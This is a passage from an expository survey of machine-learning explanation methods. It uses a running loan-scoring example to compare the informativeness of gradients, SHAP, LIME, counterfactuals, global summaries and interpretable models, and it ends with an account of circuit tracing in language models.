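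An explanation that covers employment status can distinguish the two lenders. If the applicant had been an employee with the same finances, the first lender would have given a score of 25 and the second a score of −5. Whether Shapley values reveal the difference depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a self-employed person who earns 30 and owes 10, the two lenders' attributions are identical. If the baseline is an employee who earns 50 and owes 10, the attribution to self-employment is −12.5 at the first lender and +12.5 at the second.

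Even that comparison reveals little about most other applicants. The attributions depend on only eight scores, one for each way of mixing the two people's incomes, debts and employment statuses. A third lender could give the same eight scores as the first and score everyone else differently.

### Which models an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of what someone learns from an explanation. The person starts with a set M of models they consider possible. Learning the output for one input x₀ narrows this to M₁, the models in M that give x₀ that output. The explanation narrows it further to M₂, the models in M₁ for which the same explanation would also be correct.

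It isn't enough for M₂ to be smaller than M₁. A decision tree splits people at thresholds, so its output is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees that split at exactly the applicant's income. But a tree that splits a penny lower remains possible, and it will almost certainly treat everyone else the same way. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the models' predictions for a random sample of people. An explanation is informative if

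Pr( patterns of M₂ on the sample ⊊ patterns of M₁ on the sample ) > 0.

A pattern is one model's list of predictions for everyone in the sample, and ⊊ means that M₂ can produce only some of the patterns that M₁ can. If M₂ can almost surely still produce all of them, the explanation is uninformative.

Suppose the applicant knows that the lender subtracts *a* points per thousand of debt for employees and *b* for self-employed people, but doesn't know *a* or *b*. The score of 10 means that 40 − 15*b* = 10, so *b* is 2. If the lender then explains that each thousand of debt lowered the score by 2 points, the applicant learns nothing new, and *a* could still be anything. But if the lender writes that an employee with the same finances would have been approved, then 40 − 15*a* is at least 20, so *a* is at most 4/3, which rules out the second lender's formula.

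How informative an explanation is depends on what the person already knew. If the lender had disclosed only the refusal and not the score, the applicant could have inferred only that b was more than 4/3, and would have learned something new from an explanation of how much debt lowered the score.

An explanation can also be faithful without being informative. If a lender explained the score of 10 by repeating it, the explanation would be faithful but uninformative. The definition is still lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's predictions in even a tiny region. Günther and colleagues regard this as a minimum requirement, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation is useful.

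### Complex models and simple ones

Many common explanations fail this test if the model may be arbitrarily complex, and pass it if the person knows that the model is simple enough:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are limited in size and in how fast they change |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | All continuous functions; trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
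| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | None of the classes studied | Continuous functions; trees of any depth |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |

The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable model that gives the applicant the right score, however it treats other people, and a random sample of those people. If the inputs vary continuously, nobody in the sample will match the applicant exactly, so a small enough ball around the applicant contains none of them. Near the centre of the ball, one can replace the model with the lender's real one and join the two smoothly before the edge. The modified model has the right score and gradient for the applicant, but its predictions for the sample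 haven't changed, so knowing the gradient didn't rule out those predictions. If gradients can change only at a limited rate, the modification no longer fits inside a small ball and alters the predictions for people nearby.

SHAP can also be uninformative about the rest of the model, even though it averages over the whole population. In the version that Günther and colleagues study, which fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones present, the values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every input varies continuously, almost surely nobody in the sample shares one. A deep enough tree can then give each sampled person any prediction within a tiny region around them and adjust its predictions elsewhere to keep the same average. SHAP remains uninformative even for models that add up a separate function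 of each input, if each function can be a tree of any depth.

Loan data differs slightly, since many people share the applicant's employment status. The construction should still work if the average stays correct within each employment group. It fails if the lender sorts every input into a fixed number of bands, because a large enough sample can then include every combination of bands. SHAP is informative for such models when every combination occurs in the population. It can become uninformative again when two inputs always vary together, because its values then depend partly on combinations that no real person has.

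A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant about the model's other decisions if no smaller change would have altered the outcome, because everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that change then gets the same decision. Ordinary search programs can't guarantee that no smaller change exists. A letter that names only a change in debt doesn't guarantee it either, even if no smaller change to any single input would have worked. A search over single inputs covers only people who match the applicant exactly on every other input, and there are almost no such people in continuous data.

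Günther and colleagues prove that, for the complex classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules not overlap. An auditor with explanations for a thousand applicants couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions about a new sample of applicants.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the auditor would do no better with a million of the model's actual decisions. A complex enough model could match all of them and still either approve or refuse the next application. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error, as statisticians do, can still use a random sample of decisions to estimate how often the lender refuses self-employed people. The theorem shows that explanations don't provide certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave to future research what many explanations could establish with high probability.

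### Guessing a model's behaviour from attributions

People usually have a particular question, such as whether repaying some debt would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

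The user has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one input varies within some range of its current value. For instance, the score may rise or fall as debt increases. Let specificity be the user's chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model that fits. For any way of deciding from the attributions alone,

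specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets one half for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, as an average over other people does. It also assumes that the possible models can combine any behaviour under consideration inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

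A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender uses only debt and gives 20 points to someone who owes 10 and 10 points to someone who owes 15. With the smaller debt as the baseline, a complete method must give the larger debt an attribution of −10, however the score changes between the two. If the score falls steadily, someone who owes 15 gains 2 points by repaying 1. If it instead drops to 5 at a debt of 13 and then climbs back to 10, that person loses 2.5 points by repaying 1.

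Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the usual way on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. They also used the methods to judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

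A gradient describes how the output responds to a small enough change. But without a limit on how fast the gradient varies, nobody can know how small the change must be, so the gradient is still uninformative under Günther and colleagues' theorem.

Running the model on altered inputs works better. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and a user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, then n runs at random points give

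sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For a rate of 1, a change of 0.01 in the output and a movement of 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. If ten inputs may all move together, as with the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect the effect over 90% of the time.

### Models that people actually use

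Lenders don't pick their models at random from everything mathematically possible, and trained models often behave regularly near a given input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measured how well weighted sums of five inputs imitated a model, first across the whole input space and then in smaller neighbourhoods, down to one where about one input in seven changed. The error fell by a factor of about 3 on census data about income and 1.7 on two other datasets. It didn't fall on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, where the model seems to have had little local structure.

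A developer looking for bugs can tolerate such exceptions, and Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a useful rule of thumb for that purpose. The applicant is in a harder position because an ordinary explanation doesn't show whether the model behaves regularly near their own case.

Explanations of simple models can fall short too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions which give each input its own number can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The two lenders' formulas are equally simple, yet an explanation in terms of income and debt doesn't reveal how either lender treats employees. Knowing that a model is simple lets people infer something about other cases, but not necessarily the ones they care about.

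Another reply is that an explanation can suggest what to test. If the first lender writes that debt counted double, an auditor may check whether this holds for everyone by running the model on an employee who earns 40 and owes 10. A score of 30 rules out the second lender's formula. In practice this may be the best use of explanations, since an auditor with many possible questions needs a way to choose among them. But it requires access to the model, and the auditor's conclusion then rests on the test rather than the explanation.

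### Stating where an explanation holds

The lender can also say how far its explanation applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who receive a counterfactual usually read too much into it. An applicant who is told they need $10,000 more in the bank may plan to save for two years. They are then assuming that saving more than $10,000 would also work, that being two years older won't matter, and perhaps that similar people would get the same advice. Each of these assumptions can be false. For example, if the model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, an applicant who saves slightly more than $10,000 may be refused again.

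The team therefore proposes a card that states which assumptions hold. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card states that an applicant without savings should save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice still holds for larger savings if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The card also describes the region of similar applicants who would get the same refusal and advice. The team proves that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative even for complex models.

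Cards would distinguish the two lenders. Both can tell the refused applicant that they would be approved with a debt of 10. The first can add that they would still be approved if they took a job at the same income, because their score would then be 30. The second would have to warn that if they took the job, they would be refused again even with that debt, because their score would be 10.

Comparing SHAP values across similar people doesn't reliably show how one person's prediction would change if an input changed. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that a 43-year-old patient has a negative attribution for age, while 53-year-old patients have attributions near zero. The doctor might infer that the patient's predicted risk of heart disease would be higher if they were older. In one of the paper's examples, a plot of the attributions for similar patients rises with age, but the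 patient's predicted risk falls when age increases and everything else stays fixed. Changing age can also change the attributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show this. The doctor's inference is sound if, at least among similar patients, the model just adds up separate effects. The first lender's formula does this among the self-employed, but not when the comparison includes employees.

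Someone has to find the region before putting it on a card. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for the largest box around the input in which the explanation stays accurate enough. The program runs the model without looking inside it. It samples cases in a box, then tries a larger box if the explanation works for all of them and a smaller one if it fails for any. If the explanation fails for one case in a thousand, 3,000 random samples will miss every failure about 5% of the time. A more elaborate version samples more heavily where the explanation has come closest to failing.

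The shape of the region matters as well as its size. The box extends equally far in every direction, so with money in thousands and employment coded as 0 or 1, it has to extend less than 1 unit each way to avoid including applicants with the other employment status. For the rule income − 2 × debt, it would cover no more than incomes from 39 to 41 and debts from 14 to 16, although the rule is right for every self-employed applicant. "This applies to all self-employed applicants" describes the range much more usefully, but the program can't find that description by enlarging a box.

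A stated range is also only as reliable as the lender that provides it. The applicant can't check it without running the model, but a regulator can test a sample of the cases the card covers, and one counterexample refutes the claim. A counterfactual without a range makes no claim about other cases, so the regulator can't test it this way.

### Explaining one case and committing to a rule

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can explain a single event without also claiming something general. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) apply philosophical theories of explanation to refused loans in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to derive it from exceptionless general laws and the circumstances. Under this definition, some derivations count as explanations when they shouldn't. From the generalisation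 that men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant, one can derive that John Jones, who takes them, won't get pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason.

James Woodward's theory instead requires a generalisation that relates causes to effects and remains true when someone changes the causes. If the generalisation is Y = G(X), there must be at least one change in X, from x₀ to x₁, for which G correctly gives a different result:

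G(x₀) = y₀ ≠ G(x₁) = y₁.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that such a generalisation may hold only within a limited domain and need not be a law. For the refused applicant, "income minus twice the debt" qualifies because it correctly predicts that reducing the debt from 15 to 10 would raise the score from 10 to 20. Both lenders can give this explanation without claiming anything about employees.

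White and d'Avila Garcez think that a counterfactual alone explains little. They imagine a Mr Jones, whom a bank refuses at an income of $32,000 but would have approved at $35,000. He doesn't know whether a smaller increase would make no difference, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They want the explanation to include an equation as well. CLEAR, the method introduced in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), fits one near the input and reports how well it predicts actual counterfactuals. For one person, it estimated that being married would raise the predicted probability of a high income from 0.26 to 0.61. The model's actual output was 0.57, so the user can see that the estimate was off by 0.04.

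Their objection is strongest when someone wants to understand the model. Mr Jones may need only the figure of $35,000, if he can reach it without changing anything else. By giving him that figure, the bank already commits itself to a small generalisation that covers two incomes. An equation extends that generalisation to other incomes.

Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward treat this as a matter of degree. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) reports their view that an explanation is deeper if its generalisation holds over a wider range of changes. *Explanations from contemporary quantum theories* (2011) puts the same idea in terms of how many "what if things had been different?" questions the explanation can answer. By this measure, the first lender's complete formula explains the refusal more deeply than "income minus twice the debt", because it also covers what would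 happen if the applicant became an employee.

How far an explanation must generalise therefore depends on which alternative the person has in mind. If the applicant asks why they didn't get the loan when their employed neighbour with the same finances did, the first lender can answer that the applicant is self-employed. This implies that an employee with the same finances would get the loan, which is true at this lender. The same answer would be false at the second lender, where the applicant's score is also 10 but being self-employed raised it from −5.

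## Summarising a whole model from its inputs and outputs

An auditor who can run a lender's model but can't inspect its internals can still build a global explanation. The auditor can combine local explanations of many applicants, or measure how the outputs change across the whole population without explaining individual cases. Both methods reduce thousands of outputs to a short summary, which may describe the population accurately but be wrong about individual applicants.

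### Collecting local explanations

Nobody has time to read an explanation of every output, so Ribeiro and colleagues designed a way to pick a few LIME explanations that together represent the model. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of input j in the explanation of case i, the importance of that input across all cases is

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ).

The reader decides how many cases to look at, and the program searches for a set of that size with the highest coverage. Coverage is the sum of Iⱼ over every input that has a nonzero weight in at least one chosen case. The program adds one case at a time, always the one that raises coverage most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

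The researchers tried the method on two programs that sort texts into Christian and atheist. The first classified 94.0% of test posts correctly, but it relied on incidental features of the data, such as message headers and the names of frequent posters. On a new set of websites, it was right only 57.3% of the time. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of those words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Online workers compared the two programs' explanations of a handful of texts. Most identified the better program, and they did so more often when the coverage method had picked the texts than when the texts were picked at random.

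A few explanations can expose a fault in the whole model if the fault shows up in each of them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture mattered to the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

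The lender's rule about self-employment would be harder to detect. LIME's explanation of an employee might give debt a weight close to 1, and its explanation of the refused applicant a weight close to 2. Coverage depends only on whether an input has a weight at all, so once the program has picked the employee, the applicant's explanation adds no coverage and the program may never show it. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) also point out, in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, that local formulas tend to miss sudden jumps in the output. A varied selection of formulas doesn't help if they all miss the jump.

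SHAP values are easier to combine because they are all in the units of the output. The usual summary ranks inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, as in the ranking Okeson and colleagues showed to developers, but this hides how an input's effects vary from person to person. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows those differences by plotting a dot for each person. In its model of the risk of death, trained on 14,407 Americans, several medical tests had a low average but very large attributions for a few people, and those rare effects always raised the predicted risk. Plotting systolic blood pressure against its attribution also showed that a pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts in different people, and by more in the young.

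For the loan model, such a plot would show the interaction but understate its size. Suppose half of all applicants are self-employed, regardless of their finances, and the baseline is the whole population. The dots for debt then form two lines. The attribution falls by 1.75 points for each thousand owed among the self-employed, and by 1.25 among employees. The true effects are 2 and 1. Shapley values split the joint effect of debt and employment status equally between the two inputs, so half of it appears in the plot for employment status instead. Lundberg and colleagues address this by calculating a separate value for each pair of inputs.

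They also applied SHAP to a model's errors instead of its outputs, to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last. Partway through the data, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms jumped when the swap began. Plots of these attributions also revealed a real fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

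Analysts often go further and drop inputs whose average SHAP value is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that this is unsafe by constructing a model that uses an input for real cases even though the input's SHAP value is zero in every one of them. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic mixtures of different people's data, and the outputs for those mixtures can cancel the input's effect on real cases. Slack and colleagues used the same weakness to hide discrimination. Analysts can fix the problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average covers the mixtures too. A small average then guarantees that the input has little effect, but a large one may only mean that the input matters for people who couldn't exist.

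### Averages that describe nobody

Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot, from 2001, skips the local explanations. To find the average effect of debt, an analyst gives every applicant the same debt d, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the scores:

PD(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(d, other inputs of person i).

Repeating this for many values of d gives a curve. If half the lender's applicants are self-employed, the curve is a straight line that falls by 1.5 points for each thousand owed. No applicant's score falls at that rate, because every employee loses 1 point per thousand and every self-employed person loses 2. The average would be even more misleading if each increase in an input added a point for half the population and subtracted one for the other half, because the curve would be flat and the input would appear to have no effect.

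*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes drawing a curve for each person instead of only their average. For the loan model, this produces lines with two slopes. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bicycle rental model in which the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on days off. The average curve hides this difference. Individual curves show that people or days differ, but not which input makes them differ, and the plot becomes hard to read when there are several interactions. Despite these limits, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers to draw individual curves or a separate average curve for each subgroup.

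Like Kernel SHAP, partial dependence runs the model on combinations of features that no real person could have. Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations. The analyst cuts the range of debts into short intervals, measures how the score changes across each interval for the people already in it, and adds up the average changes. The result for the loan model is still −1.5, because the method averages over employees and the self-employed, as partial dependence does.

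Global importance scores compress the model even further, to one number per input. A common one is calculated by shuffling an input's values among the applicants and measuring how much worse the model performs. Shuffling employment status would change it for about half the lender's applicants, and the model's score for each of them would move by the size of their debt. The importance score would therefore reflect the average debt. It wouldn't show that being self-employed lowers an applicant's score, or that employment status makes no difference for people without debts.

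A global surrogate is a simple model, which an auditor can read, fitted to imitate the original everywhere. It can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority. For example, the summary income − debt matches the original model for every employee but might match it for only 60% of the self-employed. If the self-employed are a tenth of applicants, the summary is right 96% of the time overall, and an auditor who saw only that figure would probably accept it. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes measures that would expose the problem, including the largest gap between any group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is 36 percentage points here.

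*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted two kinds of surrogate, a sparse decision tree and a sum of separate curves, and found gaps of up to 13.5% between the surrogates' accuracy for a subgroup and their average accuracy. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority, so an auditor can't find it just by checking the smallest group.

### Splitting the population into regions

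If one average fits nobody, the auditor can divide the applicants into groups whose members the model treats alike and summarise each group. These regional explanations fall between local and global ones. For the loan model, a single split on employment status is enough, because the curve for debt within each group is then exactly right for every member.

The split is hard to find without knowing the formula. *REPID* (2022) takes one input at a time and grows a decision tree that separates people whose curves for that input have different shapes. GADGET, by Herbinger and colleagues, looks for splits that work for several inputs at once. They applied it to a model that rates 3,373 criminal defendants as high or low risk. On average, the predicted risk fell with age and rose steeply over the first ten prior crimes. GADGET split the defendants into four groups, by age and then by number of prior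 crimes, which removed 86% of the variation caused by interactions. The predicted risk was high for defendants aged about 20, but it fell very quickly with age among those with few prior crimes.

Correlated inputs can lead the search to split on the wrong input. In a simulation where two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET, applied to a neural network, chose the wrong one in 30% of runs when it used partial dependence and in none when it used accumulated local effects.

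A regional explanation also needs to include the rule that defines its region. *GRANITE* restricts the baseline to people in the same region, unless the analyst chooses a baseline from outside it. By default, the refused applicant's attribution for self-employment would therefore be zero, and the penalty would appear only in the split.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) groups people by which inputs matter to the model's predictions for them. Its method, R-LOCO, first measures how much worse the prediction for each person becomes when a model makes it without each input in turn. It then groups people with similar results and gives each member the group's averages as an explanation. The method needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so it would suit an auditor who isn't allowed to run the lender's model.

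They tested it on artificial models for which they knew the right answer. The simplest one adds inputs 1 and 2 if input 6 is negative, and inputs 3 and 4 otherwise. The table shows how many of the relevant inputs the methods ranked at the top in each case.

| Method | Sum of two inputs | Sum of three curved effects | Products of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| Same importance measure over the whole population | 50% | 50% | 50% |
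| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

SHAP does badly because it averages over what would happen if input 6 had the opposite sign, so it gives credit to inputs that the model did not use in this case. This is not a mistake if someone asks why they scored lower than people in general. The test assumes that the reader wants to know only which inputs the model used given the actual sign of input 6. It also favours a method that looks for regions, because every model in the test is made up of regions.

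Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on two real datasets by blanking out inputs and measuring how far the model's performance fell. R-LOCO did better than every other method on diabetes data. On Californian house prices, it was best at finding the top three inputs, while another regional method was slightly better at finding the rest. Lundberg and colleagues had grouped people by their SHAP values to find patients who were at risk for similar reasons. Grouping people this way worked no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data.

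R-LOCO squares the changes it measures, so it doesn't distinguish an input that raises the output from one that lowers it by the same amount. Amoukou and Brunel give an artificial example, and the loan model provides another. Suppose the average debt is 15 and half the applicants are self-employed. Without employment status, the best guess for anyone with the refused applicant's income and debt is 17.5. That is 7.5 too high for the applicant and 7.5 too low for an employee with the same finances. Leaving out debt changes neither prediction, since both owe the average amount, and leaving out income changes both equally. The method would therefore group the two together, although the lender refuses one and approves the other. Amoukou and Brunel suggest recording the direction of each change as well as its size, which would separate them.

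Another recent approach, in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), looks for a region where most inputs get a certain kind of output, while most inputs outside it don't. An anchor meets only the first condition. An applicant would learn from the second that leaving the region is likely to change the result. The paper tests the method on two credit datasets and one about mushrooms.

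### Reasons that are enough to settle an output

Some researchers want explanations with a mathematical guarantee. A sufficient reason for one output is a set of inputs that guarantees that output, whatever values the other inputs take. If a loan applicant earns 15, income alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, because no debt or job could bring the score up to 20. For the refused applicant who earns 40, no single input is sufficient. The probabilistic version, like an anchor, only requires high enough precision, which is the share of random cases matching on the listed inputs that have the same output. The threshold might be 90%. The global version averages this share over all cases, so it measures how often two people who match on those inputs get the same output.

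Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that explaining a whole model is often easier here than explaining one output. A small version of the loan problem shows why. Suppose everyone earns 40, half owe 15 and half owe 25, and half of each group are self-employed. The lender approves only the employees who owe 15. The refused applicant is self-employed and owes 15.

| Inputs that must match | Chance that a match of the refused applicant is also refused | Chance that two matching people get the same decision |
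|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Debt | 50% | 75% |
| Employment status | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

For the one applicant, adding debt to an empty list makes the explanation worse, because most people are refused but only half of those who owe 15 are. On average over everyone, adding an input never makes the explanation worse. A program can therefore start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time until no single removal would keep the average above the threshold. At that point, removing several inputs at once wouldn't work either. For a single output, removing several at once might still work, so the program can miss a shorter list.

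Bassan and colleagues show that this procedure finds a global list with nothing superfluous, and that its running time grows manageably with the number of inputs. This holds for any model, including neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. For decision trees, it also holds when the inputs vary independently. Finding such a list for a single output is NP-hard in these settings, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A fast program can also come within a known factor of the shortest possible global list if the inputs are independent, but for a single output no fast program can guarantee any such factor, even with a dataset of one case.

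The global version is easier partly because its requirements are weaker. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, stress that the answer is a set of inputs without their values. It might list debt and employment status without showing which debts lead to refusal or whom the lender penalises. It also has to be right only on average. In the small example, employment status alone would meet a 75% threshold, even though it doesn't determine the outcome for employees, half of whom the lender refuses. An applicant can't use such a list to contest a decision, though an auditor could use it to decide what to examine.

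Koriche and Bounia also criticise building the list one input at a time from a dataset. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and inputs that matter only in combination look useless when tried alone. Their method queries the model on new cases and measures how much of its behaviour depends on each combination. They built a test case in which one input looks helpful by itself and the others help only together. Adding inputs one by one left an error of 25% in 28 of 30 runs with lists of three or more inputs, while the new method made no errors in 40 runs. On real data the advantage was much smaller. The one-by-one method was never more than 0.018 from the lowest possible error, and it took under a second, compared with up to 41 minutes for the new method.

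Even the best short list of inputs can leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. For a neural network trained on German credit data, the best three yes-or-no inputs were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for over 18 months, and whether savings were under 100 marks. Two applicants who match on all three still get different predictions about a quarter of the time.

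### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that doesn't need such a summary. The applicant can put 40, 15 and 1 into the lender's formula and see that the debt counted twice. The auditor can read the same formula to see whose debts count twice. The local and global explanations can't contradict each other or misrepresent the model, because the formula they both use is the model.

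Rudin expects readable models to be accurate because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Rudin therefore suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. A weaker proposal would make companies that sell opaque models report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The lender would then have to look for a readable model before claiming that none is good enough.

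The evidence on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model is mixed. Rudin's strongest example is the three rules that match COMPAS, but Lundberg and colleagues found that large collections of decision trees predicted better than linear models on all three of their medical datasets. Linear models are only one kind of readable model, though. A linear model can't double the debts of the self-employed unless someone adds that term by hand, whereas a short list of rules or a small tree could learn to treat the self-employed differently. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the variation between individual curves to decide where a readable model should treat groups of people differently.

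Plumb and colleagues report a model that explains its own predictions and was at least as accurate as random forests on several public datasets. Each prediction comes from a short weighted sum, so an applicant would get a faithful account of their own score. But a random forest determines how the weights change from person to person, so an auditor would still need a summary of the whole model.

A model can also be easy to read but misleading about the world. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, the linear model, which couldn't represent the curve, began to give weight to irrelevant inputs, even while it was still as accurate as the tree-based models. The researchers conclude that the trees are easier to interpret, which is a good reason for a medical researcher to prefer them. But a refused loan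 applicant needs to know if the lender's model relies on an irrelevant input, and a linear formula shows this.

A familiar form doesn't make every question easy either. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through a decision tree, but some conditions on that path may be unnecessary, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for trees. This objection matters little for a tree small enough to print on a page, which is the kind Rudin recommends. A more practical objection is that, in the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a formula's weights were worse at noticing its mistakes.

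The most serious limit is that Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tables of meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. Ribeiro and colleagues objected in 2016 that a formula with five to ten inputs is unsuitable for text, where thousands of words may matter. No formula that a person could work through by hand can generate conversation, so a lender that gives its applications to a language model can't meet Rudin's standard.

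## Tracing one answer inside a language model, and mapping the whole

A lender that uses a language model has no formula to show anyone, but researchers with access to the model's internals can try to trace its computation directly instead of relying on the reasons it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming the internal steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. The diagram, called an attribution graph, is a local explanation, but its parts also help produce other answers, so researchers hope to connect them into a map of the whole model.

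### From a prompt to a graph

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, updates the lists in a series of layers, and predicts the next token from the last token's final list. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Its units, called neurons, take the token's list as input and add to it.

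Many neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain an answer in terms of neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning patterns of activity that stand for a concept.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, find features by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. If x is a token's list at layer ℓ, the activities of that layer's features are

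a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can add to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one, so the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, and a penalty on active features keeps most of them at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

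Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This test was harder than predicting ordinary text, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answers by itself.

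For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add fixed error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they freeze attention so that each token draws on earlier tokens exactly as much as it did in the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is little evidence that the features are good, since the error terms would make up the difference however bad the features were.

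With attention frozen, the features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

which is the source's activity times the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as Shapley values add up to a score. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. Nothing leads into an error node, so the explanation stops there.

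A short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the researchers have to discard most of them. They make the weights positive, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the influence that travels along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

They then keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. For one made-up acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

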